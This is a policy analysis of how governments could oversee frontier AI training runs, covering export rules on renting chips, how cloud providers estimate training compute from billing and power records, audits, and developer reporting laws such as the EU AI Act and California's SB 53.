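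Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators had relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014. If BIS now treats some of those deployments as violations, operators will have reason to fight it and will be less willing to volunteer the customer lists BIS needs.

The penalty for existing operators is also uneven. A company that plans to buy more chips every year has much more to lose from future export restrictions than one that has finished building and expects its present chips to last several years. BIS can also act against a government that tolerates evasion, by restricting its exports to the United States or requiring licences for more chips, and can put the companies involved on the Entity List. That gives Malaysia or Thailand a reason to watch its own data centres, though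 BIS would first have to find out about the evasion.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step against loopholes that China had used for years. The first commercial effects suggest that the industry expects enforcement. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news item on findings by the research firm of that name, reports that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. Nvidia reportedly told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. Some of these effects may last only until companies work out whether they need licences.

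SemiAnalysis also found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. That is enough for fifteen 100-megawatt training runs, and a rule on renting does not affect chips already there. The firm expects that Chinese labs may move their training to China and keep overseas data centres for inference, the kind of shift Egan and Heim had warned about. A Malaysian operator might answer BIS's questions about a customer's training run because it wants more American chips, but an operator in China has no such reason.

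## Measuring a training run from the records of one provider or several

The November rule limits how many chips a Chinese customer may rent. A rule about frontier training runs depends instead on the total FLOP used to train one model. The developer knows that total. A cloud provider can estimate it from records it keeps for its own purposes, fairly well if the whole run took place on its machines but badly if part of it took place elsewhere.

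### What a provider already records

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six companies between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already hold most of the information that would help measure a run.

| Kind of record | Examples | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses, times of access | All providers |
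| Rental records | Type and number of machines, hours of use | All providers, for billing |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Most providers, for maintenance |
| Server measurements | How hard each accelerator is working, traffic to its memory | Some providers |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | Only the customer |

Rental records are the most reliable of these, because a customer can hardly alter its own bill. Power and network traffic measurements add detail. Servers that constantly exchange large amounts of data are probably working on the same job, and a meter on the cluster's outside connection helps to show whether machines elsewhere are taking part.

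Providers have the least detail about the customers who matter most for oversight, because those customers tend to rent bare-metal servers. A provider usually needs to run some of its own software on a server to measure each accelerator, and a bare-metal rental rules that out. The provider then has to rely on power use, network traffic and billing records.

A provider also knows the purpose of a job only from what the customer tells it, which matters for some rules. Executive Order 14110 had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A provider could have measured the size of such a run but could not have told whether the data was DNA or English text.

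### Counting the FLOP

To estimate a customer's compute, a provider multiplies four numbers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula, following Heim and colleagues:

FLOP = number of accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × active seconds

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, according to its maker. Utilisation is the average fraction of that speed the chips reach. Active seconds are the time the chips spent working for the customer.

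Suppose a developer rents 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100. At 40 percent utilisation, they perform 4×10¹⁹ FLOP per second in total and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The provider's bills show the number of accelerators and the time, but utilisation is much less certain. If the provider cannot measure it, Avellar and Grunewald suggest assuming a standard value or estimating it from power consumption. The value chosen can determine whether the run crosses a threshold. Over the same 29 days, the 100,000 accelerators would perform 7.5×10²⁵ FLOP at 30 percent utilisation and 1.25×10²⁶ at 50 percent. Figures from monitoring software can mislead, because the software often uses "utilisation" for the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all, and a chip can be busy all day at 40 percent of its peak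 speed.

An example from Heim and colleagues shows how much such estimates can vary. They assume 34 percent utilisation when they calculate that 60,000 H100s would need 90 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. At the H100's full 16-bit speed, those figures give about 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP. The calculation may use a lower peak speed or include a margin. A provider and a regulator could therefore both follow the formula carefully and reach totals that differ by a factor of about 1.6.

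Peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Executive Order 14110 counted operations without specifying a format. The developer chooses the format in its code, so a provider may have to guess it, as outsiders do. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3×10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, but in a reply to backslashN on LessWrong he says it probably used 16-bit arithmetic and about half as much hardware time as he had supposed. The problem will be larger with Nvidia's Rubin chips, which he says are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

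Power readings cannot replace a direct count of the arithmetic a server performs, because a server's electricity draw does not rise in proportion to that arithmetic, even though it is much higher when the server is working than when it is idle. A provider can make a better estimate by calibrating power readings for each type of chip, ideally on the kind of job the customer is running.

Chips could in principle measure a training run themselves. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has internal counters for FLOP, memory access and power, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can tamper with them. They would be good enough when the provider and customer both want an accurate figure. Tamper-resistant meters do not exist yet, and the paper cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop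 and another four years to spread widely.

Despite these uncertainties, the total compute a customer used at one provider sets an upper limit on the size of any single training run there, whether the customer used it for one large run, ten small ones or a chatbot. If OpenAI had used 8×10²⁵ FLOP on Microsoft's machines in a year when it used no others, it could not have trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model that year. Microsoft could have established this without knowing anything about OpenAI's code, by assuming the highest plausible utilisation and number of operations per second.

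### The same run at three suppliers

Now suppose the developer openly divides the 10²⁶ FLOP run among three suppliers, each providing a third of the accelerators. Each supplier records about 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP. The run has reached the threshold, but no supplier has recorded enough computation for its customer to reach it.

If a developer uses one provider, a total below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold proves that every training run was below it too. With three providers, the largest possible run is the sum of the three totals, so the developer could have used almost 3×10²⁶ FLOP to train a model even if each provider accurately reports a total just under 10²⁶. With six, the limit is almost 6×10²⁶, which is more than the estimate for Grok 4.

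A pretraining run is unlikely to be split into equal thirds, because the machines have to stay synchronised, but developers already spread training over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the sites are not public. Google trained Gemini in its own data centres, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 while Microsoft was still its exclusive provider, so one company probably had all the records in each case.

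A developer would more plausibly split a run by stage, with pretraining at one supplier and reinforcement learning at another. If pretraining took 6×10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning took 4×10²⁵, neither supplier would record the full 10²⁶. A developer could also divide a run deliberately to stay below a threshold, but each supplier's count would be too low even if the developer had no intention of evading it.

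Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both the speed and the total amount of a customer's computing. In the example with equal thirds, each supplier's machines would perform about 1.3×10¹⁹ FLOP per second, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 87 days. If the rule covered any customer with enough capacity to reach the threshold within 90 days, all three suppliers would have to report the developer on the first day of the run.

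The speed test catches the run because it applies whatever the customer is doing, so it also catches many other kinds of work. A company that used 33,000 accelerators to answer its users' questions would meet the same test. Every large supplier of OpenAI or Anthropic would probably report that company permanently. To narrow the list, a provider has to distinguish training from other work.

### Recognising training from outside

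Workload classification uses outside signals, such as power use and network traffic, to tell whether a customer is training a model. Frontier pretraining keeps tens of thousands of accelerators working at a fairly constant rate for weeks. The accelerators exchange data with one another in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Inference load, by contrast, tends to rise and fall with the number of users.

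Heim and colleagues propose that each provider start with the few machine configurations on which a developer could train a frontier model efficiently. The provider would run or simulate known jobs on them and record the signals. It would use these to set simple thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs into categories. Customers renting these configurations would declare what they intended to run, and the provider would compare this with the classifier's result. If the two disagreed, or the classifier was unsure, staff would ask the customer.

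The usual evidence that this can work is a classifier that correctly distinguished AI jobs of ten model architectures about 95 percent of the time. It was trained on measurements that MIT researchers had published from more than 3,000 jobs on a university computing cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the result as accuracy at identifying AI training. That seems too generous, since telling one kind of neural network from another is a different task from picking out a frontier run among thousands of customers' jobs.

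Heim and colleagues also doubt that the result would carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly produced the labelled jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and on only a few hardware configurations. Even if a classifier kept its 95 percent accuracy, most of the jobs it flagged could be false alarms. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs. A classifier that labelled 95 percent of each kind correctly would find nine or ten of the runs but also flag about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong.

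The harm from false flags depends on what happens after a customer is flagged. A provider's sales staff could contact 60 flagged customers in a few days, and most would have a simple explanation. If the provider had to report every flag to a government, 50 innocent companies would come under suspicion. The declarations in Heim and colleagues' procedure therefore serve a practical purpose.

Little is known about how well classifiers identify a customer's workload when the customer is trying to hide it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no systematic tests of this, and it reports that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across providers. It also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Pretraining the open model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, and a 100-megawatt run uses 2.4 million, so a meter can certainly detect the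 larger run. But the meter can't distinguish that run from a climate simulation or a financial model that uses the same amount of power.

Reinforcement learning is probably the hardest stage of training to recognise, because much of the work consists of copies of the model attempting tasks, which is inference. Heim and colleagues are confident only about recognising large-scale pretraining and inference. This omission was small in early 2024 but is larger now, because developers get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1. The two had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests and o1 scored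 142.5.

Pretraining loss was also the same for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.5. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that Anthropic tested the two companies' models in different configurations, so the scores are only roughly comparable across companies, but this doesn't affect the comparison among the three Claude models. Even a provider that recognised pretraining perfectly could record nothing unusual about the stage in which these models improved.

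### What the contracts allow

The terms of service described earlier bar a provider from inspecting a customer's code and data, but are less restrictive about measuring the machines. Heim and colleagues regard power and traffic readings as metadata, meaning information about a job rather than its contents. They think providers would have to set out in their terms how they collect, store and use the readings, but wouldn't need to change their existing policies much.

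That may be too relaxed, because detailed metadata can reveal trade secrets. The classifier in the MIT study identified the type of network a job was using without access to its code, an ability that would be useful to competitors as well as regulators. Heim and colleagues concede that some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data. A frontier developer keeps its model's architecture, size and training schedule secret, and it negotiates its own contract instead of accepting the standard terms. It could demand that its provider keep only the records needed for billing and maintenance, unless the law required more.

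Compute totals are much less revealing. A provider can multiply accelerators by hours using only the bill, which the customer already knows it has. Heim and colleagues also propose that a provider report a customer only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which would keep most information from governments. A developer with one provider would then have reasonable privacy until its total approached the threshold. With three providers the arrangement fails, because a provider that records 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP has no reason to suspect that a run has crossed a 10²⁶ threshold.

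Confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove a fact about a run without disclosing anything else. A protected area of the chip would sign a statement about, for instance, how much compute the run used or which tests the developer carried out, and the provider or a regulator would check the signature. Several organisations are developing software for this, but Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested it in commercial use, and that work on training runs was less advanced than work on finished models. A signed statement could move with a model from one provider to the next, unlike a provider's own records.

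### Audits twice a year

Avellar and Grunewald propose a more routine use of the records, which they call compute provisioning audits. Their September 2026 paper, first published a month earlier by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, looks for measures that governments could introduce within about a year to enforce export controls.

The provider would collect its cluster allocation logs and billing records for the period, linked to a unique identifier for each customer, and add readings of utilisation or power where it had them. It would then use the formula above to calculate the FLOP for each customer's jobs, add them up and check the sum against the accelerator-hours on the customer's bills. Twice a year it would report each customer's total to BIS or to independent auditors, with the supporting records.

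Checking a provider's bills against the money it received makes it harder for the provider to leave jobs out, but is less useful for catching one that assumes too low a utilisation. A regulator could prevent such underestimates by requiring every provider to use the same standard value unless it could document another. The totals would then be comparable, even if none was exactly right.

The half-yearly schedule suits a limit on total supply better than oversight of a single run. If the 29-day run in the example started on January 1, it would finish that month, but the report would reach BIS in July at the earliest. By then the developer might have released the model. Someone could use the report to check whether the developer had told the truth about the run, but not to intervene during it.

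The audits would also miss the best-known developers. Avellar and Grunewald were considering a possible condition on foreign cloud companies that buy American chips, which would cap the compute they could supply to non-American customers. To limit the intrusion, they suggest auditing only customers in high-risk countries that use more than a set number of GPU-hours per quarter. OpenAI's use of Microsoft's machines in Texas would fall outside the scheme, and export law would be a poor basis for including it.

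The November rule can be applied without FLOP counts because its threshold is a speed. Avellar and Grunewald describe the audits as novel and relatively invasive, and rate their likely effectiveness as medium. That rating seems fair for foreign customers of foreign clouds. The audits might work better than they suggest for an American lab with a single provider, because the provider has all the records and the auditor can get them without going through a foreign government.

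### Who could add up the records

To deal with customers who use several providers at once, Avellar and Grunewald want cloud companies to share information through a common platform. They model it on a program under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects American banks from liability when they exchange information about possible money laundering or terrorist financing. Banks that each notice a few odd payments can discover together that the payments belong to one scheme.

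A cloud version would require broader sharing. Banks use the 314(b) scheme for customers they have some reason to suspect, but cloud companies would have to pool figures on customers who had done nothing wrong, because only the combined total would show whether a run was over the threshold. Providers already exchange some customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, as Heim and colleagues note, but that information is mostly about whether customers pay their bills.

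The main legal obstacle is competition law, which restricts competitors from exchanging sensitive business information, such as prices, capacity or sales to particular customers, when this could weaken competition between them. If Amazon knew how much compute Anthropic bought from Google each month, it could judge how badly Anthropic needed more and raise its price accordingly. Google could do the same if it knew Anthropic's purchases from Amazon. Anthropic would then pay more, even though the purpose of the exchange was oversight.

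Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would apply only to the few providers able to host such runs and to customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more. The small number of companies reduces the paperwork but makes the legal problem harder, because exchanging sales figures is most worrying in a market with only a few large sellers.

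Customers would also object. A sudden rise in a developer's total shows that it is preparing something large, and when one supplier's figure falls as another's rises, the change shows where the developer's business is going. Some suppliers sell AI models that compete with their customers', so they would learn a rival product's schedule.

The providers could share less by using cryptography. Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim proposed, would let two companies find which customers they had in common. Secure summation could then add up the figures for each customer. Each provider would split its figure into random pieces and send one piece to each of the other companies. Every company would add up the pieces it held and publish the result, and the published results would sum to the customer's total without revealing any single provider's share. With only two providers this protects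 nothing, because each can subtract its own figure from the total. With three, each still learns how much the customer buys from the other two combined. The companies could avoid that by computing only whether the total exceeds the threshold, though the procedure would be more complicated.

A government agency could add up the figures instead. Each provider would report to the agency and learn nothing about its competitors. The agency would need legal power to demand the reports, since American companies generally may not hand customer records to the government voluntarily. The government already keeps comparable information confidential. Exporters must file shipment details electronically, and BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read the filings, but the government doesn't publish them, for commercial and national-security reasons.

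BIS might struggle with the extra work. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully solve these problems. They suggest an online platform that would use language models to review documents automatically. Adding up the compute figures is simple, at least for a few dozen large customers. It would be harder to match names, since a developer may rent through subsidiaries or partners, and to get figures from companies abroad. A list of every frontier developer's compute would also be a valuable target for spies.

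Alternatively, each provider could open its records to an accredited independent auditor, which would add up the totals and tell the government only about customers above the threshold. The accreditation system does not exist yet. An auditor that examined only one provider would see only that provider's partial record, so one firm would need to audit all of a developer's suppliers, or the firms would need to share their results.

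### Frontier models below the threshold

A complete set of records can fail to reveal a frontier run, though it was reasonable to think otherwise until December 2026. That month, Kaplan said that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders had generally estimated more. backslashN noted that, according to a clarification on social media, the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Even if every one of Anthropic's suppliers had reported its share and an agency had added the shares correctly, the total for each of those models would have been below 10²⁶ FLOP.

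In March 2025, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Some later models probably are, and Nesov thinks that Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, may be among them.

Kaplan attributes the low figures to fast algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, he added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did not limit its own pace. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

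In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says companies are also "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the training recipes that work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in the same article that a lab wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a large run.

This makes a customer's total compute use a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, when the global stock was equivalent to around 20 million H100s. OpenAI's share would then have been equivalent to two to three million H100s. At a fifth of full speed, the rate behind the estimates in the previous section, these would perform 10²⁶ FLOP every two or three days. A half-yearly report on OpenAI would therefore show a total at least sixty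 times the threshold, whether or not the company had trained a very large model.

Anthropic's total would be similarly uninformative. You contrasts the company's compute spending between July and September 2026 with $433 million for the whole of 2023. At SpaceX's prices, that quarter's spending would have bought about ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Any supplier that received a tenth of it could therefore record 10²⁶ FLOP in the quarter without hosting a single run of that size.

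Provider reports based on totals would therefore list a developer's large suppliers every quarter because of experiments and inference, but would not single out a frontier model trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic recommends, would cover that model. It would also cover a 10²⁶ FLOP run split equally among three suppliers, because each part would exceed the threshold. A 2×10²⁵ FLOP run split the same way would still fall below it at each supplier. The lower threshold would add more companies doing nothing of interest to the list of customers.

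IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its models fall between the two figures. He also wants regulators to consider not only the size of a single run but also what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, neither of which cloud providers record.

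Reports on individual jobs would be more useful than totals. A provider could list the largest groups of linked accelerators that each customer used continuously, with the length and estimated FLOP of each job. A pretraining run of 5×10²⁵ FLOP, which Heim and colleagues estimate is equivalent to 30,000 H100s running for 90 days, would then appear as one entry instead of being hidden in a half-yearly total. Reinforcement learning would still be hard to separate from inference. If the developer had moved the model between providers, an agency would also need the developer to identify the model before it could link the stages of training.

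Anthropic has offered to disclose some information that its suppliers lack. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute, and describes a plan for evaluators from several outside organisations to work inside the company. The evaluators' access to internal systems and data would be comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

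Provider totals could help check such disclosures. If Anthropic told evaluators that it had used 10²⁷ FLOP in a quarter, and its suppliers' records totaled twice that, the company's disclosure would have omitted half of its computing. The comparison would work regardless of the number or size of the runs, as long as evaluators had figures from every supplier.

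## Labs that own their data centres, and rules that bind the developer

A regulator can compare a developer's disclosures with its suppliers' totals only if the developer uses outside suppliers. Google, Meta and xAI train mostly on machines that they or their parent companies own, so no outside company keeps a record of the run. Several governments instead require developers to report, and in 2026 some labs agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

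### How much of the labs' compute is rented

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The ownership information in the last column comes mainly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | Capacity in H100s | 90 percent range | Who owns the machines |
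|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Mostly Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX, its parent company |

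OpenAI and Anthropic account for 2.9 million of the 6.1 million H100s, or 48 percent. The rented share would be 30 percent if the true figures for those two were at the bottom of their ranges and the others were at the top, and 64 percent in the opposite case. Both extremes are unlikely, so about half is a reasonable estimate.

The estimate covers inference as well as research and training. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on them. If Anthropic's share was 60 percent, the two companies together used the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s for research and training. That would be half of the five developers' research and training compute if the other three used half their capacity this way, and 40 percent if they used three quarters.

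The rented share has probably risen in 2026. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic planned to more than triple its capacity. SpaceX has also begun renting machines to Anthropic and Google, so some chips that were owned are now rented. But Google and Meta have been building data centres too, so it is unclear how much the share has changed.

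### Dedicated sites and leased chips

Some rented sites have only one tenant. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle by the end of 2025. Together they have the computing power of 470,000 H100s, or two fifths of everything Anthropic was using. Amazon owns the site, and Anthropic is its only user or by far the largest, so Amazon does not have to work out whose jobs are running there. Microsoft was in the same position with the supercomputer it built for OpenAI in 2020. A dedicated site can give a clearer record of a developer's computing use than a shared one, as long as a separate company operates the machines.

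The firms that own Anthropic's leased chips and manage the buildings may not log what Anthropic runs. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Anthropic has signed about $530 billion of data-centre leases. If Anthropic trains its largest models in those buildings, outsiders will find it almost as hard to check as Google, even though Anthropic owns very little.

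xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre for its own models. While xAI was the only user, an overseer would have had only xAI's account of what ran there. SpaceX now rents the site to Anthropic, so a second company has reason to keep track of the machines.

Since January 2025, OpenAI has had Microsoft's permission to build its own computing capacity, but Epoch AI's documentation from September 2026 describes virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute as belonging to their cloud partners.

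### Why customer checks fail

Know-your-customer rules rely on the cloud provider and its customer being separate companies with different interests. The provider wants the customer's money but risks a fine if it fails to report the customer. When Google DeepMind trains a model in a Google data centre, the identity check would only confirm that the customer is Google, and the employee who decided whether to report the run would work for the same chief executive as the people who ordered it.

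For a lab that owns its data centres, the lack of an invoice is a bigger loss to oversight than the lack of an identity check. When Anthropic rents from Amazon, the same chip-hours appear in Amazon's revenue and Anthropic's costs, and different accountants audit the two sets of books. Understating the compute would mean falsifying both. Google has detailed logs of which team used which chips, but it can define the categories as it likes, and no other company's accounts have to match its logs.

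Companies can also build clusters that attract little notice. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins distinguish public clouds, which sell to many customers on demand, from private clusters, which a company uses itself or rents to another firm. Meta trained its early Llama models on private clusters. An expert interviewed for the paper in 2023 or 2024 argued that if smuggled chips were reaching China, they were probably going into private clusters, because a public cloud that openly evaded the export controls would endanger its legitimate business with Nvidia.

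### Rules that bind the developer

Executive Order 14110 covered labs that own their data centres because it put duties on whoever trained the model or held the machines. A developer planning or carrying out a run above 10²⁶ FLOP had to report its training activities, how it protected the weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, which 760 H100s could reach in just over a week.

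The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and total computing power. Google and Meta would have had to report such clusters, as cloud companies would. The reports would have given officials a list of the sites where a run above the threshold could finish within about a month. But the order counted only machines in a single data centre, so a company with two linked sites of half that size did not have to report them.

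In September 2024 BIS proposed to make this reporting routine. Each quarter, an American company would have told BIS whether it had carried out a run above 10²⁶ FLOP or acquired a cluster above the limit, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions for the company to answer within 30 days. It expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. The six-month horizon was the most useful part, because officials would have learned of most runs before they began. Half-yearly audits of provider records cannot give that advance notice. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

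The European Union's AI Act is the broadest rule in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The total includes compute used for reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data as well as for pretraining, according to the Commission's guidelines, which allow the estimate to be off by up to 30 percent. Under the Act's timetable, the notification duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

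The EU can regulate American developers because they want to sell in Europe, so a developer that kept a model entirely for its own research might argue that it had nothing to notify. The EU could not have regulated these developers through its own data centres. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six large cloud companies in October 2023, they found one cloud region in the EU that offered H100s, compared with eight in the United States.

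Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later reinforcement learning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks they find in using their own models internally. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model they release, and must report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law does not require developers to tell the state when a training run starts or how many FLOP it used.

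New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | A run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or a very large cluster | Report the run, its security and test results, or the cluster | Revoked in January 2025 |
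| BIS proposal of September 2024 | The same, including plans for the next six months | Notify BIS each quarter and answer its questions | Not binding; BIS had not finalised it when the order ended |
| EU AI Act | A model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California's SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents | In force |
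| New York's RAISE Act | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, those models fall outside the state laws' reporting duties for new frontier models, though the EU's lower threshold may still cover them.

No federal statute has replaced the executive order. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord that *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the audit reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text raises the possibility that the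 steps could later become law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as continued self-regulation.

In December the White House added deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company has until December 31 to hire its auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a schedule for technical controls. It has until January 31, 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of these steps concerns the size or location of a training run. Microsoft and Amazon, which hold many of the records a compute auditor would need, did not sign.

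### What a provider's record adds to a developer's report

The developer knows which jobs belonged to the same model, how many operations they took, what data went in and which suppliers took part. When pretraining and reinforcement learning run on different companies' chips, only the developer can easily add up the operations, as the EU and California rules require. It can also report a run before it begins. Providing this information takes almost no effort. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish the figures right away.

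But the developer also counts its own training compute. Its choice of utilisation rate or number format can change the total by a factor of two, and a developer just above a threshold has a reason to choose the lower figure. Outsiders who have only the developer's report would find this hard to detect.

Epoch AI's work on OpenAI shows how a second source can help check a developer's disclosure. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into 1.74 million H100s. Epoch AI also estimated 1.64 million from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI had reportedly spent on cloud computing that year. The two figures are close, so OpenAI's disclosure is probably about right. For the end of 2024, the same methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, a proportionally much larger gap.

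The figures for Anthropic are less consistent. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic had reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. Epoch AI suggests several innocent explanations, including cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year. A regulator with Amazon's and Google's usage records could find out which was right.

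Google DeepMind makes no comparable payments for most of its machines, which is partly why Epoch AI's estimate for it has such a wide range. Epoch AI attributes the uncertainty about Google and Meta to how each parent divides its chips among its frontier lab, outside customers and other AI work. xAI also uses its parent's machines, but it has the narrowest range of the five, probably because more of its computing is done at a few well-known sites.

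A cloud provider's records can also reveal a run that the developer has not declared. If Anthropic told officials that it had no large run under way while 60,000 of Amazon's chips were working together around the clock, Amazon would have grounds to question the statement. If a developer did not declare a run in its own data centre, no outside provider would have a record of it.

How much this matters depends on how likely a developer is to hide a run. Google and Meta are listed companies with a lot to lose from lying to a regulator. Hundreds of their employees would probably know about a frontier run, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers. These companies seem more likely to choose assumptions that favour them than to hide a run. A little-known company is more likely to hide one, but it usually has to rent its chips, so its provider would have a record. A rich company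 or government could still avoid detection if it owned its chips and its staff kept quiet.

A regulator has the best check on a developer with one outside provider, because that provider can confirm the developer's total and would notice a missing run. With several suppliers, the company that hosted an undeclared run would still have a record of it, but to find it, someone would have to combine the suppliers' records. A developer that uses only its own machines offers neither check, so a regulator would have to create a substitute.

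One substitute is to audit the data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that auditors of the largest sites receive detailed, anonymised usage reports. An auditor could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor would learn nothing else about its work. Inspectors could later visit to check the chips against the reports and look for tampering. The puzzles would work better at a site that was supposed to be idle or running small jobs than at a Google data centre where most chips are legitimately busy.

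The same proposal would make access to advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight. This would put pressure on Meta, which buys most of its chips from Nvidia. Google is less exposed. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and its own TPUs make up about three quarters of that. A government could still put pressure on the factories that make TPUs, but that would be a much bigger step than refusing a sale.

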